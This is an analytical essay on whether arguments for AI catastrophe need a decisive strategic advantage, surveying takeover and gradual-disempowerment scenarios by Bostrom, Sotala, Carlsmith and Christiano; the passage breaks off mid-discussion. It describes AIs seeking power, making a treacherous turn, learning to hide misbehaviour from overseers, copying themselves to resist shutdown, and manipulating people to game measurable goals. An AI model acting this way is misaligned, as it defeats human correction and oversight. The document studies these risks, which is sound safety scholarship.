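# Do arguments for AI catastrophe need a decisive capability advantage?

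## The classical argument and the advantage it assumes

Some AI researchers and philosophers fear that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could cause human extinction or take control of the future from humans. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the best-known argument for this fear in *Superintelligence* (2014), where he compared humanity's prospects with those of gorillas, whose survival now depends mostly on human decisions. In *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, Pimpale traces the parts of this argument to earlier work by I. J. Good and Eliezer Yudkowsky. Good, a statistician, proposed in 1965 that an ultraintelligent machine would be better than humans at designing still more intelligent machines. Yudkowsky, an early advocate of AI safety, was predicting by 2001 that such machines would drive humanity extinct if left unchecked.

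In outline, the argument runs as follows:

1. Humans will build AI far more capable than themselves.
2. The AI's goals will conflict with human interests.
3. Power helps with nearly any goal, so the AI will seek power.
4. The AI will be capable enough to take over the world, even if humans resist.
5. Therefore humanity will lose control of its future for good.

Defenders of the classical argument still state its conclusion in the strongest form. *Book Review*, an essay on the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, quotes their prediction that everyone on Earth will die if any group anywhere builds superintelligence with anything like present techniques.

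The conflict of goals in premise 2 starts from Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. In *Taking superintelligence seriously*, a review of Bostrom's book, Brundage (2015) gives the example of an agent with Einstein's intellect whose only aim is to count the blades of grass in a yard. This shows that a clash of goals is possible, but showing that it is likely requires looking at how developers give AI systems their goals. The usual term for the problem is misalignment, which the philosopher Joe Carlsmith defines as unintended behaviour that arises from problems with a system's objectives. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, give a small example in which developers rewarded a system for scoring points in a boat-racing video game, and it steered in circles collecting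 points instead of winning the race.

Misalignment comes in degrees. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, remarks that a system that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would count as misaligned but would threaten nobody. The argument requires an AI that gives far too little weight to the harm of disempowering humans, or that wants something else badly enough to outweigh that harm.

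Premise 3 is Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis. In an example from Bales and colleagues, an AI that aims only to prove theorems would still find money useful, because it could hire research assistants and buy computers. Thorstad accepts that power is useful in this way but denies that the rest follows. Money would serve many of his own goals, he writes, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. For the rest to follow, an AI would have to want power so much that it would accept permanently disempowering humanity to get it. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) takes objections of this kind to show that the thesis lacks support, since nobody has yet produced a satisfactory formal argument for it in its general form.

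### Where the decisive advantage comes in

Even if all this is right and a misaligned AI wants power over humans, it still has to get that power. Bostrom calls what it would need a decisive strategic advantage, meaning technological and other advantages large enough for complete world domination. Katja Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence 7*, her notes for an online reading group on his book, also describes a singleton, a single decision-making agency strong enough to solve every major global coordination problem. A project with a decisive advantage could make itself a singleton, but would not necessarily do so.

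The decisive advantage therefore supports premise 4 but not premises 2 and 3, since a perfectly benevolent AI could have one too. The argument depended on such an advantage long before the term existed. Bostrom wrote in 2002 that a superintelligence with mistaken goals might annihilate humankind, "assuming its enormous intellectual advantage gives it the power to do so" (quoted in Kasirzadeh 2024, *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*). The advantage also accounts for the words "for good" in the conclusion. Humans have often regained control after losing it, but they could not regain it from an opponent that no existing or future force could dislodge.

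Whether an advantage is decisive depends on the opposition. The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that a technology that would have sufficed to dominate the world in the year 1000 might not suffice today. Domination may also be harder than destruction, because whoever dominates has to survive every later attack, so an AI could be capable of wrecking civilisation but not of ruling it.

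In any story where AIs permanently displace humans, AIs end up in a dominant position. Nobody disputes this final dominance. The disputed claim is that an AI must have an equally large advantage at the start, before it has taken any power from humans.

### Why the premise attracted doubt

Much of the doubt concerns takeoff, the transition from one level of AI capability to a much higher and riskier one. In a fast takeoff, an AI might go from human level to strongly superhuman within hours or weeks. CeSIA's AI safety textbook describes a slow takeoff in which the world economy might grow by 10 to 30 per cent a year before accelerating further, and people would have time to find and fix faults in their safety methods. Speed matters because it turns a small lead in time into a large lead in capability. Bostrom writes that the leading project in a technology has historically been a few months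 to a few years ahead of the next. A project with a three-month lead would finish a week-long takeoff before any rival began one, but the same lead might make little difference if takeoff lasted ten years.

Takeoff can also be concentrated or spread out. In a single-AI scenario, one system pulls far ahead of all others. For example, one laboratory's AI might become superhuman while its competitors' systems are still at human level. In a many-AI scenario, no system has such a lead. For example, millions of human-level AIs from rival firms might run much of the economy and the armed forces. The classical argument fits the single-AI scenario, which is usually supposed to come about through an intelligence explosion, in which an AI improves itself and so becomes better at making further improvements.

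Benthall (2017), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, argues against that route. He uses Bostrom's equation dI/dt = O/R, where I is the system's intelligence, O is the effort put into improving it, and R is its "recalcitrance", or resistance to improvement. If the system contributes to its own improvement, O grows with I. If R is constant, I then grows exponentially, which is the explosion. But if R also rises in proportion to I, because the easy discoveries come first, dI/dt approaches a constant and growth is only linear. Benthall thinks R does rise for prediction, on which most other skills depend, because accuracy has a maximum, hardware limits speed, and the system has to get new data from the outside world. These constraints limit what an AI can do by rewriting its own code, but they are weaker if its owners keep buying it hardware and data. Benthall himself does not call the argument decisive.

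Because Benthall judges an explosion improbable, he concludes that concern about a hostile AI takeover is misplaced and that people should worry about data access and storage instead. This inference is more questionable, because it treats the takeover as essential to the case for concern. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, regards this as a common mistake. He argues that many people find a rogue superintelligence implausible and wrongly dismiss existential risk along with it, when the deeper danger is the power that such AI would confer and how easily people could then make dangerous technologies. Nielsen's point shows that there can be reason for concern without a takeover, but it does not support the classical argument, because human misuse does not require a misaligned AI.

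Other critics accept that AI may become very capable but doubt that the capability would be concentrated in one place. The economist Robin Hanson, whom Brundage quotes, holds that intelligence is a collection of many good mental modules, so "there's no one place to improve it" and no obvious way for one project to get far ahead of the rest of the world. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, estimated in a guest contribution to Grace's notes that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need something like a 10,000-fold increase in productivity to outcompete everyone else. That would make it equal to ten trillion dollars of ordinary spending, which is still only a modest fraction of world output. One reader objected that a project need not out-produce the world if it can steal from it or overpower its armies. Christiano replied that AI looks better suited to production than to war,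 and that governments would be more likely to seize a rich firm's assets than the firm would be to seize theirs. He agreed with Bostrom that a very fast jump in capability, particularly one that surprised most of the world, would lead to a decisive advantage, but he doubted that such a jump would happen.

Grace adds that even if the jump occurs, all the copies of an AI could together be worth more than the rest of humanity's efforts and still have no decisive advantage, because they might belong to different owners and work for different ends. New technologies normally spread this way.

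A single AI would also have to defeat humanity with all its armies, governments, courts and computers, and probably with other AIs on humanity's side. Pimpale collects the objections that apply here: a new weapon takes physical experiments and materials as well as intelligence, armed forces need time to integrate it, and a country under attack may still be able to retaliate with a few nuclear missiles. Premise 4 therefore requires more than intelligence, though these objections don't prove that a takeover is impossible.

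By 2019 several writers had stopped relying on the premise. Adamczewski (2019), in *A shift in arguments for AI risk*, found that the argument in *Superintelligence* needs a discontinuous jump in capability to explain three things: how one system gains a decisive advantage, why humans cannot solve alignment by trial and error, and why an AI is likely to make a "treacherous turn", behaving well only until it is strong enough not to. Christiano and Grace no longer assumed such a jump but still worried about misalignment. Writers disagree about how large a change this was. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* describes it as a loss of confidence in one kind of takeoff that left the basic assumptions in place. A 2019 essay by Daniel Kokotajlo, included in the EA Forum's reading list on the topic, argues that even a soft takeoff can produce a decisive advantage.

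### What counts as losing

The argument's conclusion also needs careful definition. Disempowerment means that nearly all humans permanently lose the ability to shape what happens to them and to the world. For example, people might live in comfort while none of their votes, strikes or laws changes anything the AIs do. Existential catastrophe is a broader term. Bostrom (2009) defines an existential disaster as one that causes the extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtails its potential. An engineered virus would cause one if it killed everyone or left only a few survivors who could never rebuild.

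Writers on AI catastrophe usually assume that disempowerment is an existential catastrophe, but whether it is depends on how much humans lose. *AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, 2026) distinguishes a loss of autonomy, in which humans can no longer make meaningful choices about their own destiny, from a mere loss of control, in which AIs govern politically but leave people a good deal of freedom in their private lives. It counts only the loss of autonomy as a failure of humanity to survive. This distinction matters because an argument that doesn't assume a decisive advantage may well establish only a loss of control.

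### Putting probabilities together

Arguments with several premises call for conditional probabilities, where the conditional probability of a claim is its probability assuming that another claim is true. Cappelen and colleagues work with an argument of two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. If the first has a probability of 20 per cent, and the chance that extremely powerful AI would destroy humanity is 25 per cent, the probability that both things happen is 0.20 × 0.25 = 0.05, or 5 per cent. The second figure has to be conditional because an overall estimate of the chance that AI destroys humanity already includes the possibility that powerful AI never arrives, and multiplying that estimate by 20 per cent would count the possibility twice.

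The same arithmetic shows what is at stake in the decisive advantage. Let A be the claim that some AI starts with one, and C the claim that misaligned AI causes an existential catastrophe. Then

P(C) = P(A) × P(C given A) + P(not A) × P(C given not A).

In an invented example, A has a probability of 10 per cent and catastrophe would follow in 60 per cent of such cases, so the first product is 6 per cent. If catastrophe would follow in only 5 per cent of the cases without a decisive advantage, the second product is 0.90 × 0.05, or 4.5 per cent, which is three-quarters as large. The classical argument concerns only the first product. A critic who persuades everyone that A is very improbable removes most of that product but does not reduce the 5 per cent chance of catastrophe in cases without a decisive advantage.

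### Doing without it

Bales and colleagues list three ways AIs might come to hold power, and only one is superior ability. AIs might also be very numerous, since software is cheap to copy, and humans might hand power to them, as when a military gives AI control of its drones.

Four reformulations of the argument develop such possibilities. Many misaligned systems, none of them dominant, might together disempower humanity. Carlsmith's version of the argument allows for this by referring to systems in the plural. AIs might gradually accumulate influence as people hand over more work and decisions to them. They might ally with human actors who have the armies, money or legal authority that the AIs lack. Or an AI might need an advantage only over a humanity already weakened by war, disease or disorder.

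If the first misaligned systems are too weak to take over, humans should have a chance to notice the problem and correct it. An argument for catastrophe that doesn't assume a decisive advantage therefore needs a reason why they would fail. The classical argument didn't need one, because its AI left humans no time to respond. A commenter on Adamczewski's essay raised this point but was only partly reassured by it. Early misalignment might be obvious yet hard to fix, the commenter noted, and people might keep using a faulty system because it was aligned well enough to be useful.

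## Analysis of the argument: which parts of the premise can be dropped

The premise that an AI will have a decisive advantage combines several claims. In Bostrom's version, a single AI has the advantage, and has it before acting against anyone. The AI is better than humans at nearly everything that matters in a conflict, and it defeats a humanity whose armies, governments and laboratories are all functioning. Someone who doubts one of these claims can drop it and keep the rest, though dropping some weakens the argument much more than dropping others.

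### The claims inside the premise

In the 2016 post *AI risk model*, Kaj Sotala expects a single AI to keep its lead only in special circumstances, such as when the insight behind it is very hard to find, it needs hardware that few organisations can afford, or regulation restricts development to a few authorised groups. A long takeoff with open competition would produce many AIs. If one company made them all, they might share the same goals. No individual system would then need to be superintelligent, because the group could coordinate better than any group of humans. If the systems also pooled all their information, it would be hard to tell whether they were many AIs or one AI with many parts. The classical argument therefore changes very little if many AIs with the same goals replace the single AI.

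Dropping the assumption that the AIs share goals is a bigger change to the premise. Some people find conflicting goals reassuring, because humans could play the AIs off against each other. Sotala thinks it more likely that the AIs' conflict would harm humans, and that superintelligent agents would play humans off against each other. But this reply assumes that each AI is superintelligent, which a weaker premise is supposed to avoid. If the AIs were only somewhat better than people at some things, human support might well decide which of them won.

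The timing of the advantage matters more. Sotala's *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios* lists four ways for AIs to gain a decisive advantage, three of them sudden. In a hardware overhang, computers become powerful enough for general intelligence before anyone knows how to program it, so the first working algorithm can immediately run as thousands or millions of AIs. In a speed explosion, AIs design faster hardware and then use it to design the next generation sooner. The third sudden route is an intelligence explosion. In the fourth route, which is slow, firms replace workers with machines because the machines cost less and make fewer errors, the machines receive upgrades and more duties, and eventually AI that "might not remain docile forever" controls large parts of society.

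An AI that took the slow route would have no starting advantage. When a firm first gave it work, it might be worse than its human colleagues at most things, and anyone in the office could switch it off. Sotala still counts the outcome as a decisive advantage, which is reasonable because by then nobody can switch it off. The term therefore covers both the superiority an AI starts with and the position it ends up in. The classical argument assumes both, but an argument for catastrophe may need only the final position.

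The premise also assumes a broader capability advantage than the conclusion requires. An AI that was bad at running a company could still be very dangerous if it were good enough at designing viruses. How good it would have to be depends on the vaccines, hospitals and disease surveillance available at the time. Working health services might contain an outbreak that would kill millions if those services had collapsed. An AI could therefore become dangerous without improving, if human defences weakened.

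### Why AIs must still end up dominant

Any argument that ends in permanent disempowerment implies final dominance, in which the AIs hold a position that humans cannot reverse. If humans could still defeat the AIs in a war, cut off their electricity or vote to replace them, they could get their influence back, and the loss would not be permanent. The AIs are still dominant if humans could reverse their position by all acting together but never will, because human disunity is then part of what keeps the AIs in place.

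This dominance has to be strong, because AIs could become powerful without humans becoming powerless. Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, finds that writers on takeover have mostly tried to show that AIs might seize vast power, and paid much less attention to whether humans would lose theirs. He separates power-to, the ability to do a wide range of things, from power-over, the ability to get others to do things they otherwise wouldn't. A researcher who cures cancer and gets rich gains power-to, but so do the patients. The instrumental convergence thesis concerns power-to, since it holds that things like money and computers help with most goals. An argument that infers human disempowerment directly from this thesis therefore confuses the two kinds of power.

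AIs might still take power over humans as a means to their goals, either to use human labour or to stop humans interfering. But Bales thinks this is most likely in a "Goldilocks zone" of capability. Weaker AIs could not control people, while much stronger ones would gain little from human labour and have little to fear from resistance. Even within the zone, AIs might do better by trading with humans than by fighting them, as countries often do, because people under attack would retaliate with whatever AI systems they still controlled. The case for disempowerment is stronger if some AIs have goals with no limit in time or scale, because such an AI might take the resources people live on without caring whether it controlled anyone.

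The loss can also take different forms. Bales calls it domination if AIs hold illegitimate power over people, incapacitation if people can no longer build decent lives, and disenfranchisement if humanity no longer influences the course of civilisation. These can occur separately. In one of his examples, AIs take over the rest of the Milky Way but leave Earth to humans, who continue to run a flourishing society. Humanity has no say in what happens across the galaxy, but people still shape their own lives, so they are far from fully disempowered. Bales concludes that the most radical forms of human disempowerment require AIs to have extremely strong forms of power, and that the case for expecting AIs to gain them is speculative.

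His conclusion is about how much power AIs would need in the end, and it leaves open how much they need at the start. One of his reasons for taking AI power seriously is that humans may simply hand it over. Someone reformulating the argument can therefore leave out the starting advantage, but has to explain how AIs get from a weak start to a position nobody can reverse.

Extinction is an exception because humanity could not recover from it, even with no AI in control. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, distinguish three extreme outcomes: human extinction, an irreversible collapse of civilisation that some people survive, and permanent disempowerment. Only disempowerment requires AIs to be in charge afterwards.

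### A major advantage instead of a decisive one

In *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk* (2018), Sotala calls the assumption of a decisive advantage "unnecessarily strong" and proposes a weaker premise. He starts from the case of an AI that deliberately destroys human civilisation but is itself destroyed in the attack. The AI never dominates the world, so by Bostrom's definition it had no decisive advantage, yet hardly anyone would deny that a catastrophe had occurred.

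Sotala therefore requires only a major strategic advantage, which he defines as a level of technological or other advantage large enough to put human society at risk of catastrophe. He counts a risk as catastrophic if it could seriously harm people across the world and kill at least ten million of them. An AI that could release one deadly engineered virus might have a major advantage even if it had no way to govern the survivors or to survive the catastrophe itself.

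An AI can gain such an advantage from quite narrow abilities. Sotala, in *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”*, argues that people worry about superintelligence only because they assume it would have the abilities needed for a takeover. An AI with just those abilities would be equally dangerous, however "dumb" it was otherwise. He calls them crucial capabilities, and his main examples are biological warfare, cyberwarfare and social manipulation. They might appear anywhere between today's specialised systems and full superintelligence. This answers the common objection that intelligence has many dimensions and no machine will be best at all of them, since the machine needs to excel only at the abilities that a takeover requires.

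An AI may not even need to excel at anything. Sotala remarks that a person of ordinary intelligence could start a third world war if they controlled a nuclear power's arsenal. That person is dangerous because of their access, and people can give AIs access too. Sotala lists reasons people might release an AI voluntarily, including profit, competition, crime, ethical conviction, desperation and misplaced confidence in its safety. An officially confined AI could also run a company in practice if its advice had never been wrong and no manager wanted to risk their job by ignoring it.

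Sotala sets out the components of these scenarios in a table and builds examples by combining them. The classical argument is one combination among many, as a comparison with two of his other examples makes clear:

| Component | Classic takeover | Gradual takeover | Wars of the desperate AIs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic advantage | Decisive | Major | Major |
| Capability at which AIs stop cooperating | High | High | Low |
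| Source of capability | Intelligence explosion | Gradual shift in power | Crucial capabilities |
| How AIs gain autonomy | Escape | Release for economic reasons | Escape |
| Number of AIs | One | Several | Several |

In the gradual takeover, companies, governments and individuals hand one function after another to specialised AI systems, and upgrades eventually give some of these systems general intelligence. The AIs come to make all the decisions. People know this is risky, but so much depends on the AIs, and they are so profitable, that nobody takes the decisions back. Sotala credits these AIs with only a major advantage, although two years earlier he had counted the same process as a route to a decisive one. The two labels are compatible if the AIs have at most a major advantage while people are still handing over the work, and a decisive one once people can no longer take it back.

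In the "wars of the desperate AIs" scenario, many groups build misaligned systems that are not yet very capable. Each AI fears that a rival will soon overtake it, so it rebels at once despite poor odds. The rebels do catastrophic damage before humans contain them. Whether an AI would gamble like this is a question about rational choice.

The weaker premise of a major advantage, rather than a decisive one, directly supports the conclusion that AI might cause a catastrophe, but not that it might cause an existential one. Ten million deaths would be a terrible loss, but that is about one person in eight hundred. The First World War killed more than ten million people and did not permanently reduce humanity's potential.

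To reach the stronger conclusion, Sotala adds that a catastrophe could contribute to "global turbulence", in which existing institutions are challenged and people find it harder to coordinate and plan ahead. A second AI project might then go out of control and do even more damage than the first. This is possible, but the second AI would still have to be dangerous enough to finish what the first began, though against a weaker opponent. Sienicki and Sienicki divide the path to an existential outcome into stages that each need their own evidence: a harmful process has to affect the real world, spread, overcome attempts to stop it, cause a civilisation-scale catastrophe, and then defeat efforts at survival or recovery. People live in many places and in different circumstances, so a disaster that ruins one region does not automatically ruin the rest.

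Unlike some others, Dung does not weaken the premise. In *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*, Dung reasons that if an AI is capable of disempowering humanity by 2100 and tries to, humanity will be disempowered by 2100. Dung does not have to explain how people recover from a failed attempt, because on this premise an AI that can disempower humanity does not fail. It is harder, however, to show that such an AI will exist.

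### Carlsmith's six premises

The most detailed attempt to reach an existential conclusion without a decisive advantage is a report that Joe Carlsmith wrote in 2021 for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, considers AI systems with three properties. They outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power in today's world, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. They make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. They also understand reasonably well what they could achieve by gaining power over humans. He argues that by 2070:

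1. It will become possible and affordable to build such systems.
2. There will be strong incentives to build and deploy them.
3. It will be much harder to build systems that would never seek power in unintended ways than to build systems that would, but that look attractive enough to deploy anyway.
4. Some deployed systems will seek power in unintended ways and with severe effects, for example by collectively causing more than $1 trillion of damage.
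5. Some of this power-seeking will grow until, in aggregate, it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity.
6. This disempowerment will be an existential catastrophe.

Each premise assumes that the earlier ones are true. Carlsmith originally put the probability that all the premises are true at about 5 per cent, and a year later he raised this to more than 10 per cent.

The first premise requires much less than superintelligence. The systems only have to beat the best humans at *some* important tasks, so an AI could qualify through its skill at engineering while being poor at politics. Hadshar's later summary of the argument, *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023), lowers the bar further, to systems that can perform many important tasks "at or above human level". But she lists this with other properties under the heading that some systems will be capable enough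 to pose an existential risk, and it is not obvious that human-level performance at many tasks would be enough for that. If the argument depends on the condition in the heading, it still needs much of the original premise.

The fifth premise replaces the decisive advantage, and its key phrase is "in aggregate". The premise is true if one system disempowers humanity alone, as in the classical argument. It is equally true if ten thousand systems each take a little power that humans never recover, even if no system could have defeated humanity alone and none knew what the others were doing. Carlsmith notes that the misaligned behaviour of many uncoordinated systems can add up to a catastrophe for which no single deployment is responsible.

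The fifth premise is also demanding. Six hurricanes like Katrina would cause roughly a trillion dollars of damage, and Carlsmith stresses that damage of that size is very far from the end of human control. Someone could accept the first four premises and reject the fifth, expecting AI to cause several expensive disasters that people eventually bring under control.

Carlsmith chooses this formulation because he thinks people tie the risk too closely to particular kinds of takeoff. He separates five ideas that are often conflated: a fast takeoff, a discontinuous one (much faster than past trends would have predicted), a concentrated one, an intelligence explosion, and repeated self-improvement by a single system. These can occur separately. For example, capabilities might rise quickly along an existing trend while several companies stay about equally advanced. Carlsmith accepts that any of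 the five could make matters worse, but he assumes none of them because he thinks serious risk can arise without them.

He defends this with a comparison to chimpanzees. No single human or institution rules the world, and humans compete, trade and fight wars, yet chimpanzees have almost no say in what happens to them. Similarly, a world of rival AIs could leave humans with little say even if no single AI ruled it.

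The comparison with chimpanzees works well as a picture of final dominance, but it is much weaker as evidence that AI will come to dominate. As Carlsmith himself notes, chimpanzees did nothing intentional to steer human evolution, whereas humans will control many aspects of how they build AI and what they allow it to do. Greater intelligence also does not always bring control. Chimpanzees are much cleverer than mice but have never controlled the fate of mice.

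Carlsmith therefore describes more exactly when humans would be in trouble. He calls their position "tenuous" if two conditions hold together:

- basically all of the most capable AI systems are seeking power in misaligned ways; and
- those systems drive and control most scientific, technological and economic growth.

Neither condition involves a takeoff or a leading AI. If only the first held, humans might still own the factories, power stations and laboratories that the AIs depended on. If only the second held, AIs would run much of the economy, but at least some of the most capable ones could help humans against the rest.

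Together, though, the conditions describe AIs that are already close to final dominance, because systems that control most economic growth will soon control most of the economy. Carlsmith drops the assumption that one AI reaches dominance through its own superiority, but he still has to explain how a whole population of AIs reaches it while people can see it happening.

Carlsmith does not assume that an AI could take power easily. He distinguishes a system that is better than humans from one that is "arbitrarily capable". An AI might outperform the best individual workers and still lose to a large organisation with good technology, including AI systems of its own. To become more powerful, the AI might need computing hardware, and a modern chip factory costs billions of dollars. It might also need laboratories and physical experiments, which are hard to hide. Its success would depend on its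 strength relative to the defences of its own time, which will probably be better than those of 2021. But copies of an AI might coordinate and share information better than any human group, and a heavily automated economy would give them more machines to take over.

### Correction and how it fails

Suppose a deployed AI begins to seek power. If humans notice and prevent the AI from gaining or keeping that power, Carlsmith calls this correction. Correction may be simple, as when a laboratory finds that a system has tried to open a Bitcoin wallet and shuts it down, but it may be very difficult if a system has already copied itself onto an unknown number of computers around the world.

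There is good reason to expect early successes in correcting AI systems, because weak systems are easier to correct than strong ones. They are also worse at judging when they will get caught, so they should misbehave more often in situations where humans can stop them. Carlsmith calls such incidents warning shots. An early AI that lied to its developers or broke out of a test environment would be strong evidence of a problem with its training methods, and the earlier this happened, the longer people would have to respond. Ben Garfinkel, whom Carlsmith quotes, concludes that if progress is gradual and the problem is real, people should notice it well before it becomes catastrophic, and will hopefully stop building systems that keep failing.

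Carlsmith finds this too optimistic. People can recognise a problem without solving it, or solve it only on the surface. If developers penalise an AI for lying, it may learn to avoid only the lies they would detect, so its behaviour looks better but its objectives stay the same. Warning shots may also become rarer because a more capable AI is better at predicting which attempts to gain power humans will catch, and may stop making those attempts even though it still wants power. People might then think that the problem had gone away, or that the earlier incidents had been due to the AIs' stupidity. If AIs learn to foresee punishment at about the same time as they learn the value of power, there may be hardly any period of open misbehaviour.

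Finally, some people may go ahead even if everyone understands the danger. Carlsmith imagines that scientists have bred chimpanzees that are more intelligent than humans. The chimpanzees will do useful work for food and entertainment, but would take power if they saw a chance. If they could design a vaccine during a pandemic, win elections for their employers or make a billion dollars, some people would use them despite the risk, and rivals who refused would fall behind. Climate change shows that a warning alone can achieve very little. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896, governments began to discuss it at a high level in the late 1960s, and a scientific consensus began to form in the 1980s, but emissions remain a problem.

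But correction can do more than stop a single system. After a serious incident, companies may recall products, legislators pass laws and governments negotiate agreements. Carlsmith calls these corrective feedback loops, because each failure makes later ones less likely. A frightening enough incident might lead to a global ban that nobody would have considered the year before. He points out that people have refrained from human cloning mainly for ethical reasons, that nuclear accidents sharply reduced the use of nuclear power in countries like the United States, and that fewer states have nuclear weapons than he would have predicted in 1950.

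Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, thinks that recent gradual scenarios leave such reactions out. They include the feedback that increases the danger but neglect the feedback that would limit it, he argues, so that society slides towards catastrophe "without meaningful opposition". This is a fair test for any argument that doesn't assume AIs start with an advantage, because opposition has the best chance while AIs are weak. The criticism is less damaging to Carlsmith, who discusses opposition at length. Jedlička also doesn't show that opposition would succeed. He expects that the approach of very advanced AI might itself provoke severe social conflict. Such conflict could halt the deployment of AI or leave people too divided to control it.

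Carlsmith describes several ways for corrective feedback to fail. If capabilities rise very rapidly, people have less time to learn from each failure. Even if progress is gradual, failures may continue and get worse as long as nobody has found a competitive alignment method that works for more capable systems. A safe method may be slower or more expensive than a risky one, a difference known as an "alignment tax". Without strong coordination, only cautious developers accept this disadvantage, which also handicaps anyone using aligned AI to defend against misaligned AI.

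Some failures may also stay hidden long after deployment. An AI with long-term goals might behave well for years because the risk of detection is too high, then change its behaviour once other misaligned systems have disrupted society enough to improve its chances of success. In this case the weaker premises reinforce each other, because systems that could never have defeated a healthy civilisation might defeat one that other systems had already damaged.

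Humans might also detect a failure and decide not to correct it. If an AI had made so many backup copies that people could remove it only by shutting down the internet, they might prefer to let it keep some of its power. Carlsmith doubts that such compromises would be stable, because an AI with long-term goals would still have reasons to seek more power.

The assumption of many AIs therefore both helps and hurts the argument. If a hundred companies each deploy an AI with an independent 1 per cent chance of seeking power, the probability that at least one AI seeks power is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63 per cent. This is why Carlsmith treats a growing number of developers as a source of risk.

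A single weak AI cannot disempower humanity. Suppose it would take ten successful attempts, and humans have an 80 per cent chance of correcting each one. If the outcomes are independent, the probability that all ten escape correction is 0.2^10, or about one in ten million. If the same weakness in human defences determines all ten outcomes, so that either every attempt succeeds or none does, the probability is 20 per cent. The reformulated argument requires the outcomes to be correlated, closer to the second case than the first.

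There are reasons to expect failures in different AI systems to be somewhat correlated. Carlsmith observes that if alignment is difficult, it is difficult for every developer, so many systems may be misaligned in similar ways. Sienicki and Sienicki add that institutions may rely on the same models, infrastructure and decision processes, so one fault could affect them all at once. But correlation can also help the defenders, because a repair that works for one system may work for the rest. A shared flaw is most dangerous if it stays hidden, if nobody knows how to repair it, or if the people who could repair it have reasons not to. A few failures that persist for decades could support the argument as well as many simultaneous ones, but in either case its proponents have to explain why people would keep failing to correct them.

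### How much a weaker premise adds

Sotala intends his many scenarios to answer the familiar complaint that stories about AI catastrophe depend on too many improbable details. As the EA Forum's *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* explains, a disaster that requires several conditions together is at most as probable as the least probable of them. If any one of the conditions is enough, the disaster is at least as probable as the most probable of them. Carlsmith's argument is conjunctive, since all six premises have to be true, while Sotala offers a disjunction of routes. But each of those routes is itself a conjunction of choices from his table. Adding another route can never lower the total probability, though it may raise it by very little.

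The same is true of weakening a premise. A weaker premise is true in more situations and so is at least as probable, but it also gives less support to the conclusion, because the situations it adds are less dangerous. As before, let A be the claim that some AI starts with a decisive advantage, and C the claim that misaligned AI causes an existential catastrophe. Let B be a broader premise that includes A, for example that misaligned AIs start with at least a major advantage. Then

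P(B) × P(C given B) = P(A) × P(C given A) + P(B but not A) × P(C given B but not A).

Suppose that a decisive advantage has a probability of 0.2 and would lead to catastrophe 90 per cent of the time. It then contributes 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 to the probability of catastrophe. Suppose also that the broader premise, which includes these cases, has a probability of 0.6, and that catastrophe follows in 35 per cent of the cases it covers. The total probability of catastrophe under the broader premise is then 0.6 × 0.35 = 0.21. The broader premise is three times as probable as the narrow one, but the cases without a decisive advantage add only 0.03 to the probability of catastrophe.

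The figure of 35 per cent is an average over two very different groups of cases. The non-decisive cases have a probability of 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4 and contribute 0.03 to the probability of catastrophe, so catastrophe follows in only 0.03 / 0.4, or 7.5 per cent, of them. Applying the 35 per cent to these cases and then adding the 0.18 for decisive ones would give 0.18 + 0.4 × 0.35 = 0.32, which counts the danger of a decisive advantage twice.

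A proponent of the broader argument therefore has to defend the 7.5 per cent, or a higher figure, which depends on how often correction fails. If failures were so closely correlated that catastrophe followed in 30 per cent of the non-decisive cases, those cases would add 0.12 instead of 0.03. If humans almost always corrected misaligned AIs in time, those cases would add almost nothing, however probable the broader premise was.

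The calculation also shows how much of the argument remains if a decisive advantage is much less likely. Suppose a critic persuades everyone that the probability of a decisive advantage is 0.02 rather than 0.2, while the probability of the broader premise stays at 0.6 because the AIs would still have a major advantage. The decisive cases now contribute 0.02 × 0.9 = 0.018, and the others contribute 0.58 × 0.075 = 0.0435. The total falls from 21 per cent to about 6 per cent, and about 70 per cent of that comes from cases in which humans had a chance to stop the AIs and failed.

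## Theories of gradual loss of human influence

Three theories try to explain why people might fail to correct AIs they could have stopped. In all three, the loss of influence can take years or decades, and no AI has to be able to defeat humanity at the start. The theories differ in how capable the AIs must be and whether they must seek power.

### Measurable goals and influence-seeking systems

In *What failure looks like*, Christiano (2019) thinks that AI catastrophe will probably not come from a malicious AI that surprises its creators and quickly gains a decisive advantage. Unless takeoff is very fast, he expects society to fail in two overlapping ways instead.

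One theory starts from the fact that trial and error works only for goals people can measure. For example, someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and see which ones work, but someone who wants to help Bob decide whether Alice deserves his vote has no quick test of success. Similarly, reducing reported crime is easier than preventing crime. Machine learning lets people test an enormous number of strategies, so it helps them far more with measurable goals than with others.

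At first, improving the measure also serves the real goal, but stronger optimisation makes them diverge. A police force whose AI minimises complaints might hide its failures and intimidate the people who complain. Investors might own shares in ever more profitable companies while their advisers manipulate them into thinking they are changing the world. For a while, people notice such problems and respond with better measures and new rules. As the system becomes more complicated, they need AI to design the repairs, and that AI also works towards something measurable. Eventually, would-be reformers face millions of systems that pursue simple goals and resist being changed. Christiano doubts there would be a moment when everyone agreed that things had gone wrong, because people really would be getting richer for a while.

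These AIs don't have to value power for its own sake, but they do have to be good at predicting and manipulating people. The LessWrong post *The AI systems in part I of the story are NOT "narrow" or "non-agentic"* corrects readers who imagine them as simple tools.

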